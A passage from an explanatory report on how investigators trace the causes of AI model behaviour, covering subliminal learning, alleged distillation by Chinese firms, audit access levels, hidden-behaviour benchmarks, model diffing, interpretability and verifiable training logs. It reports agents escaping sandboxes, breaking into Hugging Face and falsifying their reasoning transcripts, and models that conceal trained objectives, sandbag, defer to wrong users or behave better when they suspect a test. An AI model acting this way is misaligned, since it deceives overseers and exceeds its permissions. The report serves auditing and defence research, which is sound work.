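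Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result for three animals, in both directions between the Olmo and Qwen families. But in October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. They trained many students on filtered numbers and compared each with students whose teachers had no favourite animal.

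| Teacher and student (160 million weights each) | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing a base model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for student-teacher pairs with the same base in that setting.

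Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues found the effect even when they adjusted all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Both groups mostly studied models' favourite animals, so it is uncertain how readily a habit like agreeing with customers would spread this way.

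These experiments mean that an auditor can't clear training data by reading it. The student that came to prefer wolves was trained only on ordinary lists of numbers, and there may be no particular list that caused the preference. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred, 40–92% of the effect remained in the smaller models. The auditor should therefore ask which model wrote the examples and whether it shares a base with the student. Developers often train a new model on an older one's outputs, as OpenAI did in the goblin case.

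Testing the student's behaviour has pitfalls too. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under the standard Qwen prompt. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student can also pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so an auditor who tests only for the teacher's trait may miss the change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way for an auditor with white-box access to identify the acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without the training data.

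### The dispute over Chinese models

In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. They also allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies allege that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3.

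At talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The agencies agree that distillation is legitimate and useful, but they object to the scale, the evasion of access rules, and what they call the extraction of restricted capabilities. So the officials' defence doesn't address whether the six companies did what the agencies describe.

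The agencies' account of DeepSeek lists twelve source models and nine kinds of capability, but includes no request logs or test results that an outsider could check. The agencies also write that DeepSeek used the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the two releases would still fall outside the stated period.

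Other public evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. An earlier Reuters review, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents. These documents are good evidence that the practice is widespread, because the people doing the training wrote many of them. But a paper that describes training one model on GPT's answers doesn't show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

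Many of the Chinese models have public weights, but comparing weights would not help because a distilled model need not contain any of its teacher's weights. Investigators can instead look for the teacher's influence on behaviour. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the suspected model with an earlier model from the same family. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how much better the suspected model predicts each teacher's answers than the earlier model does. The teacher whose answers show the largest improvement is the most likely source.

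This method picked the right teacher out of ten candidates for all seven real models whose teacher was publicly known. In all seven cases, though, the teacher was R1, which shows its reasoning in full. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Developers of closed models often show only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so the method may fail on these models, which are the ones at issue. It is also less reliable when the true teacher may not be among the candidates. In one such test, which used a kind of teacher that the researchers had not used to set their threshold, the method named a model that was not the teacher in five of 19 cases.

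When Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, applied the method to R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview both ranked near the top of the list of possible teachers. The researchers call such results preliminary because real models may have had several teachers that had learned from one another.

It is easier to prove that a developer copied weights than that it trained on another model's answers, because a match across thousands of hidden units has hardly any innocent explanation. Similar outputs can come from shared training texts, from a third model that taught both, or from chatbot answers that people posted online and a later developer collected. To rule these out, an investigator would want the American company's logs, which show who requested the answers, and the Chinese company's training records, which show whether it used them. But the intermediaries make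 the logs harder to interpret, and the accused company controls the training records.

American developers could make future copying easier to prove by marking their models' outputs. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to slightly change a model's choice of words so that a student model trained on its answers picks up a detectable statistical pattern. In experiments described in *Watermark Basins* (2026), students trained on marked answers did as well at mathematics as one trained on unmarked answers, so a copier would not notice a loss of quality. Rawat and colleagues note that further training can weaken or remove some marks of this kind. A mark also has to be in the answers before anyone collects them, so it could help establish where Kimi K3 came from only if Claude's answers already carried one.

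## What the finished model can reveal about its own history

An investigator without the developer's logs may have little to work with except the finished model. The pharmacy's investigator can question the assistant as often as she likes. With more access, she could examine its internal activity or compare it with an earlier version. These methods are good at showing what a model does, and sometimes how, but they are much weaker at showing what in its training caused that behavior.

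### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes levels of access by what an auditor can see and do.

| Access | What the auditor gets | How the pharmacy's investigator could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs she chooses | Ask about blood thinners in 100 different ways |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | See how close the model came to warning the customer |
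| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Find the activity that leads to agreement and suppress it |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, training data, the developer's own test results and help from its staff | Check which answers the raters rewarded |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, since an auditor can read all the documentation without ever querying the model.

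Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. When they wrote, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had mostly done only that, as far as the public knew. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. Queries also don't let them study a filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the model to explain its answer helps little, because such explanations often don't match how it arrived at the answer. For tracing causes, Casper and colleagues put most weight on outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data. Researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets, for example, found hateful and sexual material in them that others had overlooked.

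In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access but often don't need access to the whole training process. With black-box access, an auditor can be certain that an output came from the system, and she can repeat a test after the developer changes its training methods. But Cen and Alur accept that querying can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. How much access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. Queries may be enough to show that a hiring tool rejects women more often than men. The pharmacy's investigator, however, wants to know why her assistant agrees with customers, and for that purpose Casper and colleagues have the better argument.

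Outsiders have since gained more access, though unevenly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), which quotes their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. Some agents had tried to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators had far more outside-the-box access than was usual in 2024, but less black-box access than any ChatGPT user has to ChatGPT, because they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

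Other outside reviews still rely on what the developer writes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. The three METR reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

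### How much a clean test result rules out

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. If an auditor assumes that her tests are a random sample of real use, she can at least calculate how common a fault might still be. Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of uses. The chance that n random tests all miss it is

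(1 − p)ⁿ

If n random tests produce no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that limit is about 0.1%. Those tests would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 tests find a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | about 30,000 |
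| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | about 300,000 |

If people use the product a million times a day, the rarest of these faults still occurs about ten times a day.

A program can send 300,000 prompts fairly cheaply, but a person or an automated grader has to judge the answers. If an automated grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the auditor can expect about 300 false alarms along with the three real failures.

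The assumption that the tests resemble real use can also fail. Henry cites an example from Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers built 100 scenarios to tempt the model into misconduct, and it misbehaved in none of them. By the formula, that puts the rate below about 3%. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, the model wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers then used white-box access to suppress internal activity they associated with this suspicion. Misconduct rose to 8 or 9% in some versions of the experiment, though it stayed between 0 and 5% in most. Suppressing random activity had no such effect. Even the highest rate was no higher than the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Still, the original zero was not a reliable estimate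 of what the model would do outside a test.

White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from queries. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' political views. With queries alone, she can only collect examples in which it doesn't. White-box access also lets her train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander.

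The pharmacy's investigator has an advantage over someone who tests a model before release, because she already has a prompt that produced the fault. She can change one detail at a time, such as the drug, the procedure or the customer's confidence, and see when the assistant stops agreeing. The sampling limit matters to her mainly when she looks for other faults.

### Searching for a behaviour that someone has hidden

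Researchers can test auditors by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking them to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting its reward signal, then trained it further to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that they gave the model to four teams who did not know the objective, and three identified it. This is substantial evidence that people can find a concealed objective in a finished model. However, in another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

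Human teams can take part in such an experiment only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it when asked. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

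| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied prompts for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that made the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words that the target had to continue | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
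| A white-box tool meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote the varied prompts for the three most successful tools. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. These three tools count as black-box because they don't use the target's internal activity. Even so, a company that rents a model through a chat interface may be unable to use them.

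White-box tools helped with some models and not others. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a user discussed specific laws. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 14 with a white-box tool that describes internal activity in words, and 15 with a black-box tool. On models that had received the stronger training against disclosure, white-box tools lowered the average success rate by more than three percentage points. The *AuditBench* results therefore don't support a general claim that more access leads to better audits, at least when the auditor is a small model that can be distracted by noisy evidence.

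The behaviour closest to the pharmacy's complaint was deferring to users even when they are wrong. The investigator identified it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 with the Petri transcripts. But the transcripts reduced its success at identifying a concern for animal welfare from 60 runs to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator tended to follow up Petri's findings and explore less on its own. It also misread some evidence. The transcripts directly described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator took this for flattery.

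These success rates are generous, since a real investigator with ten guesses would still have to find out which was right. However, much more capable models than Haiku 4.5 are now available and might do better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a later method, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters to bring out a hidden behaviour. The paper first checked whether 13 related models from *AuditBench* clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. Seven did, and the method worked on all seven.

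All these models learned their behaviours through short, narrow fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that this may make them easier to audit than a model whose behaviour emerged gradually from many parts of its training.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An investigator who also has the model from before fine-tuning can compare the two versions to look for what changed, which researchers call model diffing. This helps narrow down the cause. If the earlier version warns the customer and the later one agrees with her, something in the training between them caused the change.

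The simplest way to compare two versions of a model is to ask both the same questions and have a third model describe how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method that examines the models' internal activity. Someone who can only query the two versions may therefore learn almost as much about their differences as someone who can also examine their internals.

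Small changes are easier to see in the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens than in its finished answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability that the assistant's answer begins with "Sensible" from 2% to 6%. An investigator who sees only finished answers would need about 375 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With grey-box access, she could read both probabilities after a single query. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses such shifts across all possible tokens, and finds that they can reveal the purpose of fine-tuning even on text unrelated to the trained behaviour. Its method was significantly better than an earlier one at detecting hidden objectives, and succeeded in harder settings where the earlier one had failed.

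Other methods compare the models' internal activity. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes the activity of both models using a shared set of directions, or recurring patterns, and looks for those that fine-tuning changed. The researchers tested this method on ten purpose-built models with 1 to 9 billion weights. It reliably found directions that caused the fine-tuned behaviour, and the researchers could use them to reduce it. Some of the models had acquired traits through subliminal learning, like the preference for wolves, so examining a finished model can uncover a trait that nobody could find by reading its training data.

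Even when an internal pattern appears only in the later model, fine-tuning may not have created it. The investigator might have shown that model new kinds of text, and the earlier one might have reacted to them in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a way to separate the two possibilities:

| | Text like the original training data | Text like the fine-tuning data |
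|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Starting point | Shows what the new text brings out |
| Fine-tuned model | Shows what the new weights bring out | Shows the effect of both |

Only patterns that are exclusive to the last cell are likely to have come from fine-tuning.

Model diffing, like comparing checkpoints, can point to a stage of training without showing which examples in it mattered. If the assistant's habit of agreeing came from forum posts in pretraining, both versions will have it, and the comparison will show little.

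### Reading a model's internal activity

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, announced a change in priorities. Its main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into components that people can interpret, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

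One reason for the change is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is demand for investigations. After several incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, Anthropic needed to find out why its models had acted as they did and explain this to the public.

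Translating internal activity into text has worked better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of numbers that records the model's internal state at one point in a text, and describes that state in words. The second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the internal state.

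The tool's output may not be true in every detail, because its training doesn't directly reward accuracy or readability, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped them diagnose several worrying behaviours. It also found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it had recognised a test without mentioning it in its text. In a separate experiment, auditing agents with the tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. The tool could therefore greatly help an investigator who has white-box access to a model when the developer refuses to show her the training data.

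Anthropic's team does not consider its white-box monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For investigations, it combines changing the context, sampling new answers, examining internal activity and trying to find which parts of the network are involved, according to *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网). AI research agents have made early progress in finding the parts responsible for some alignment problems.

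Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks full understanding is less distant and argues that the early evidence misled researchers. In one well-known image model, almost none of the neurons (calculating units) in the last layer made sense to people. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary design improvements make 99–100% of them easy to interpret, with no change to the model's size or training data. He also believes that people can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of weights, but calls this a working hypothesis. Henry notes that Goodfire has not yet begun full audits at that scale.

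If Cammarata is right, an investigator might eventually be able to follow every step by which the pharmacy's assistant reached its answer. She would then know which internal activity caused the answer, but not necessarily what caused the model to develop that activity.

### One behaviour, many possible histories

Different training histories can produce the same behaviour, so even a perfect description of the behaviour may not identify its cause, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

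In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to give models each of the 14 behaviours. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 made-up documents reporting that a model with their name behaved this way. Later training, which taught both groups not to disclose the behaviour, also included some demonstrations. An auditor can pass the test by correctly concluding that a model defers to users who are wrong, without finding out whether it first learned this from examples or from descriptions of itself.

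A model's weights may not show which data produced them. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of the numbers in its data. If the weight is 3, the data could have been 3 and 3, 1 and 5, or 0 and 6. Knowing that the weight was 2 before fine-tuning would show that the new data raised it, but not which numbers did so.

A real model has billions of weights, which retain much more about its past but still only a small part of it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in 16 bits each, holds about 1.1 trillion bits. If it was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 was, that is less than a fifth of a bit per token. This is far too little to record all of that text, so a great many different collections of text could have produced exactly the same weights.

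An investigator only needs to tell a few suspected causes apart, not recover the whole collection, and some causes leave distinctive traces. In *AuditBench*, models that learned a behaviour from documents were easier to audit and disclosed it more readily than those that learned from conversations. Some models had learned to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When the researchers made these models write the user's next message, they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which reflected their training data. An investigator agent with this tool found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one model and 14 of 16 for another, but rarely found it with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite earlier research in which an agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly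 better than agents that relied on prompts.

The pharmacy's investigator could try the same approach by making the assistant write customers' messages. She would have reason to suspect the forum if the assistant keeps producing forum posts about tooth extractions, or the contractors' sample conversations if it produces customers who expect approval for all sorts of plans. Either result would only be a lead, because the model could have read such text without learning the habit from it.

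Suppose she goes further and finds a pattern of internal activity that makes the assistant agree with customers. When she suppresses it, the assistant warns them about stopping their blood thinners. She has found a mechanism and perhaps a repair, which may be all the pharmacy needs. But the pattern could have come from the forum posts, the sample conversations, the raters' preferences, or an earlier model from which the assistant was derived. To find out which, she would need records of the training or the means to repeat part of it with one of these possible causes removed.

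## Repeating the training, and the records this needs

Retraining the pharmacy's assistant with a suspected cause removed would test that cause more directly than any attribution method, but developers rarely retrain large models for this purpose. Retraining takes a lot of computing, some of the original inputs may no longer exist, and two training runs differ by chance even when nobody has changed anything.

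How much training the developer must repeat depends on when the suspected cause was introduced. If it is the raters' scores, the developer can start from the checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning and repeat only what followed. For the larger Olmo 3 model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about nine days. If the suspected cause is 1,000 forum posts spread evenly through pretraining, the first would have appeared about a thousandth of the way in, so the developer would have to repeat almost everything, which would take about eight weeks for Olmo 3.

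### Why two identical runs differ

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds every result. The rounding makes the order of additions matter. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits,

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer first adds 1 to −10¹⁶. The exact answer is −9,999,999,999,999,999, but at that size the format can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds the result to −10¹⁶ and the 1 disappears.

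Training uses far fewer digits than this and adds up a huge number of terms at every step. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation, split each sum among thousands of parallel units. The order in which they combine the pieces depends on the chip, on how many GPUs share the job, and sometimes on which unit finishes first. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on four GPUs instead of two, and some of its next-token predictions changed before any training. With 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as with a common 16-bit format.

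*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources of variation. Chips differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and add, and some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different kinds of chip, and ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the examples when the number of GPUs changes.

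Small differences can grow from one training step to the next. Two runs that differ only in effects of this size end as meaningfully different models, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). An experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) suggests that changing only the starting weights or only the data order causes most of the variation in final loss seen when both change. The researchers trained small models five times with different starting weights, five times with a different data order, and five times with both. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, respectively. If the two sources had added up as independent errors do, changing both would have produced about 0.0105.

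This would complicate counterfactual retraining even with perfect arithmetic. Removing the forum posts also shifts the later examples, which disturbs the training much as a new seed would, even if the posts had nothing to do with blood thinners. With only one retrained model, the investigator can't tell whether the assistant changed because of what the posts said or because of this disturbance. The investigator needs several models trained with the posts and several trained without them, preferably with the same amount of unrelated text in their place.

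Suppose the share of answers that endorse the customer's plan varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. To have at least an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, she needs six models trained with the suspected cause and six without. For a 5-point effect, she needs 17 of each. At nine days per model, training those 34 models one after another would take about ten months.

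Broad effects are easier to establish than narrow ones. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models with 3 billion weights trained on artificial strings of symbols before ordinary text with models trained only on ordinary text. The extra training raised the average test score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three different seeds. But its effect on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with only one pair of models might have concluded that it did harm.

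Larger models may be somewhat more consistent across training runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models trained with different seeds became more alike early in training and then grew apart. Only the larger models later became more alike again. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones, which is a problem for anyone investigating what a model says about a particular drug.

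Repeating only the fine-tuning makes it practical to train with several seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used this approach to study cognitive biases. It fine-tuned each model with three seeds, keeping everything else the same, to check whether a bias was larger than the variation between runs.

### Training that repeats exactly

Developers can remove the accidental differences, with drawbacks that depend on how much they want to be able to change between runs.

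| Method | What can change without affecting the result | Reported extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software | Nothing | 2% |
| CertiSum | The number and arrangement of GPUs, and their maker (AMD or NVIDIA) | 11.8–60.5% with larger inputs |
| RepOps, the software behind Open-1B | The type of chip, including ordinary computer processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long in total |

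The first two figures come from Rhyner and colleagues, who developed CertiSum. Sums of 4-bit products are often exact in any order. CertiSum checks which sums are, and recalculates only the rest with a slower, exact method. Even with the extra time this takes, it was faster than ordinary 16-bit training in the tests with larger inputs. But the researchers used only 200 training steps to check that the results were identical.

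Exact repetition is also possible for a large commercial model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes calculations that repeat bit for bit throughout training and use. It reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no overall figure. DeepSeek wanted repeatable calculations partly for debugging, since engineers can find the numerical cause of a sudden anomaly more easily if they can reproduce it.

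For the same reason, ByteDance compares training runs bit by bit. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about a thousand GPUs that set off an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Expert engineers spent five days repeating the run with different options and made no progress. The cause was a timing fault that occasionally corrupted a few numbers on one GPU. The loss differed by only 0.00001 at the step where the faulty run first departed from a correct one.

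OpGuard records a short fingerprint of the numbers at matching points in two runs and finds the first point where the fingerprints differ. It has helped ByteDance diagnose 20 production faults, and reduced the time needed from days to minutes. It works because the two runs should be identical, so the first difference is strong evidence of an error. The pharmacy's investigator could not use it to find out whether the forum posts mattered, because a run without them would diverge from the original at the first missing post, whether or not the posts affected the assistant.

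Repeating reinforcement learning exactly is harder because the model writes its own training examples, so the software that generates text must repeat its output too. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this initially added about 61.5% overhead to text generation, which later work reduced to about 34%. To follow the instructions in vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a documentation page for text-generation software, the user has to remove one installed library, switch on deterministic modes in two programs and set four further options. Anyone repeating the run a year later would need a record of all these steps.

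### What to save while training is under way

| Record | Why it is hard to recover later |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the data | Web pages change or disappear, and the developer may delete its own copies |
| The order of the data | Many different orders are possible, and the finished weights don't identify the right one |
| Code and software versions | Updated libraries can do the same calculation differently |
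| Settings, including the type and arrangement of GPUs | They affect rounding, and staff may have changed them during the run |
| Random seeds | Nobody can read them off the finished weights |
| Reward scores, one for each signal | The program or model that gave them may have changed, and human raters may judge differently the second time |
| Rollouts as text | The model that wrote them changed at the next training step |
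| Checkpoints | Nobody has a practical way to run training backwards from the finished weights |

Repeating a training run requires a record of the software release and platform as well as the code. The deterministic mode in PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees repeatable results only on the same release and platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. The log should also record mishaps. The training of Open-1B stopped and restarted six times, and the software skipped ten steps after two batches produced unusually large gradients. A rerun that included those ten steps would produce different weights.

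A developer who has the reward scores and the text of the rollouts can trace a habit without repeating any training, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

Checkpoints take up the most space. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, so 100 checkpoints fill 200. The saved weights are enough for an investigator to query the model as it was at different times. To resume training from a checkpoint, she also needs the optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients that help determine the next step. Open-1B kept two such averages per weight at four bytes each, which raises the total from two bytes per weight to ten.

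The prices below assume $20 per terabyte per month, with no backup copy and no charge for retrieving the files.

| What the developer keeps for a trillion-weight model | Storage | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 checkpoints, weights only | 200 TB | $48,000 |
| 100 checkpoints with optimizer state | 1,000 TB | $240,000 |
| 810 checkpoints with optimizer state | about 8,100 TB | about $1.9 million |

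The last row is for a checkpoint every 100 steps, as with Open-1B. The text needs much less storage. At four bytes per token, the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining would fill about 24 terabytes, roughly as much as two of the larger checkpoints.

### Checking that a log is true

An outside investigator also has to know whether the developer's log is accurate. Repeating the whole run would settle this, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did so routinely would need as much computing as all the developers put together. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a log by repeating only parts of the run.

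*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a scheme to let a developer prove that it had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer saves checkpoints, the training settings, and a list of the examples in each batch. The verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first, trains on the listed batches, and compares the result with the second.

Because of rounding, repeating an honest segment may not reproduce the logged checkpoint exactly. The verifier therefore divides the distance between her result and the logged checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and her result is 0.1 units from the checkpoint, the error is 1%. She accepts the segment if the error is below some limit, but a dishonest developer can try to keep the error of a false segment below that limit.

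The number of segments the auditor should replay depends on how many might be false. If a log has 1,000 segments and 5% are false, replaying 60 at random gives her about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one segment is false, her chance of finding it is 6%.

Others soon found ways to deceive proof-of-learning. A developer could choose "random" starting weights that were already close to the finished model, or construct training examples that pushed the weights wherever it wanted. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the developer calculate the random seed from a hash of the entire dataset, so that changing a single character of the data changes both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They call the broader task proof-of-training-data, since the verifier checks which data produced the model as well as whether the developer did the work.

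They also used a short-lived effect of training, in which a model predicts its most recent examples especially well. The verifier can test whether each checkpoint predicts the examples logged just before it better than it predicts other text. This caught a log that joined two different training runs, and another that hid the join behind made-up intermediate checkpoints. These new tests took 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

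These tests can't detect text that the developer added without declaring it, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Replaying the right segment of training would reveal the addition, but a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash examples that the model hasn't written yet. This is a serious gap for investigators, since OpenAI traced its goblin problem to a reward signal.

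Later schemes close some of these gaps. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of its checkpoints before anyone draws the segments to replay, so it can't prepare only those segments. It then keeps the drawn segments and deletes the rest. This saves storage, but an investigator two years later might find that the checkpoint she needs is gone.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a signed fingerprint of the model and the data at every update, and replay a random 1% of updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer. When undeclared changes to the data were large enough for a realistic attempt to poison a model, they detected the changes almost every time. Tampering that affects 300 updates has about a 95% chance of including a replayed update, but tampering with a single update has only a 1% chance of being replayed. The practical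 version relies on a checking program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it.

If training repeats exactly, the verifier doesn't need to allow for rounding differences. Every step of Open-1B's training has a published hash, and anyone can replay a step on their own computer to check whether the hash matches. If the developer had secretly added one document, the hash for the step that used it would not match. But someone would have to replay that step to notice, and there are 80,957 steps. Replaying all of them on one GPU of the type used in training, at the same speed, would take more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps.

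A verified log covers only the training it describes. A developer could finish the logged run, fine-tune the model a little more and release the result. An auditor who has the released weights could see that they differ from the last weights in the log, but a customer who rents the model, like the pharmacy, could not.

### Models with published records

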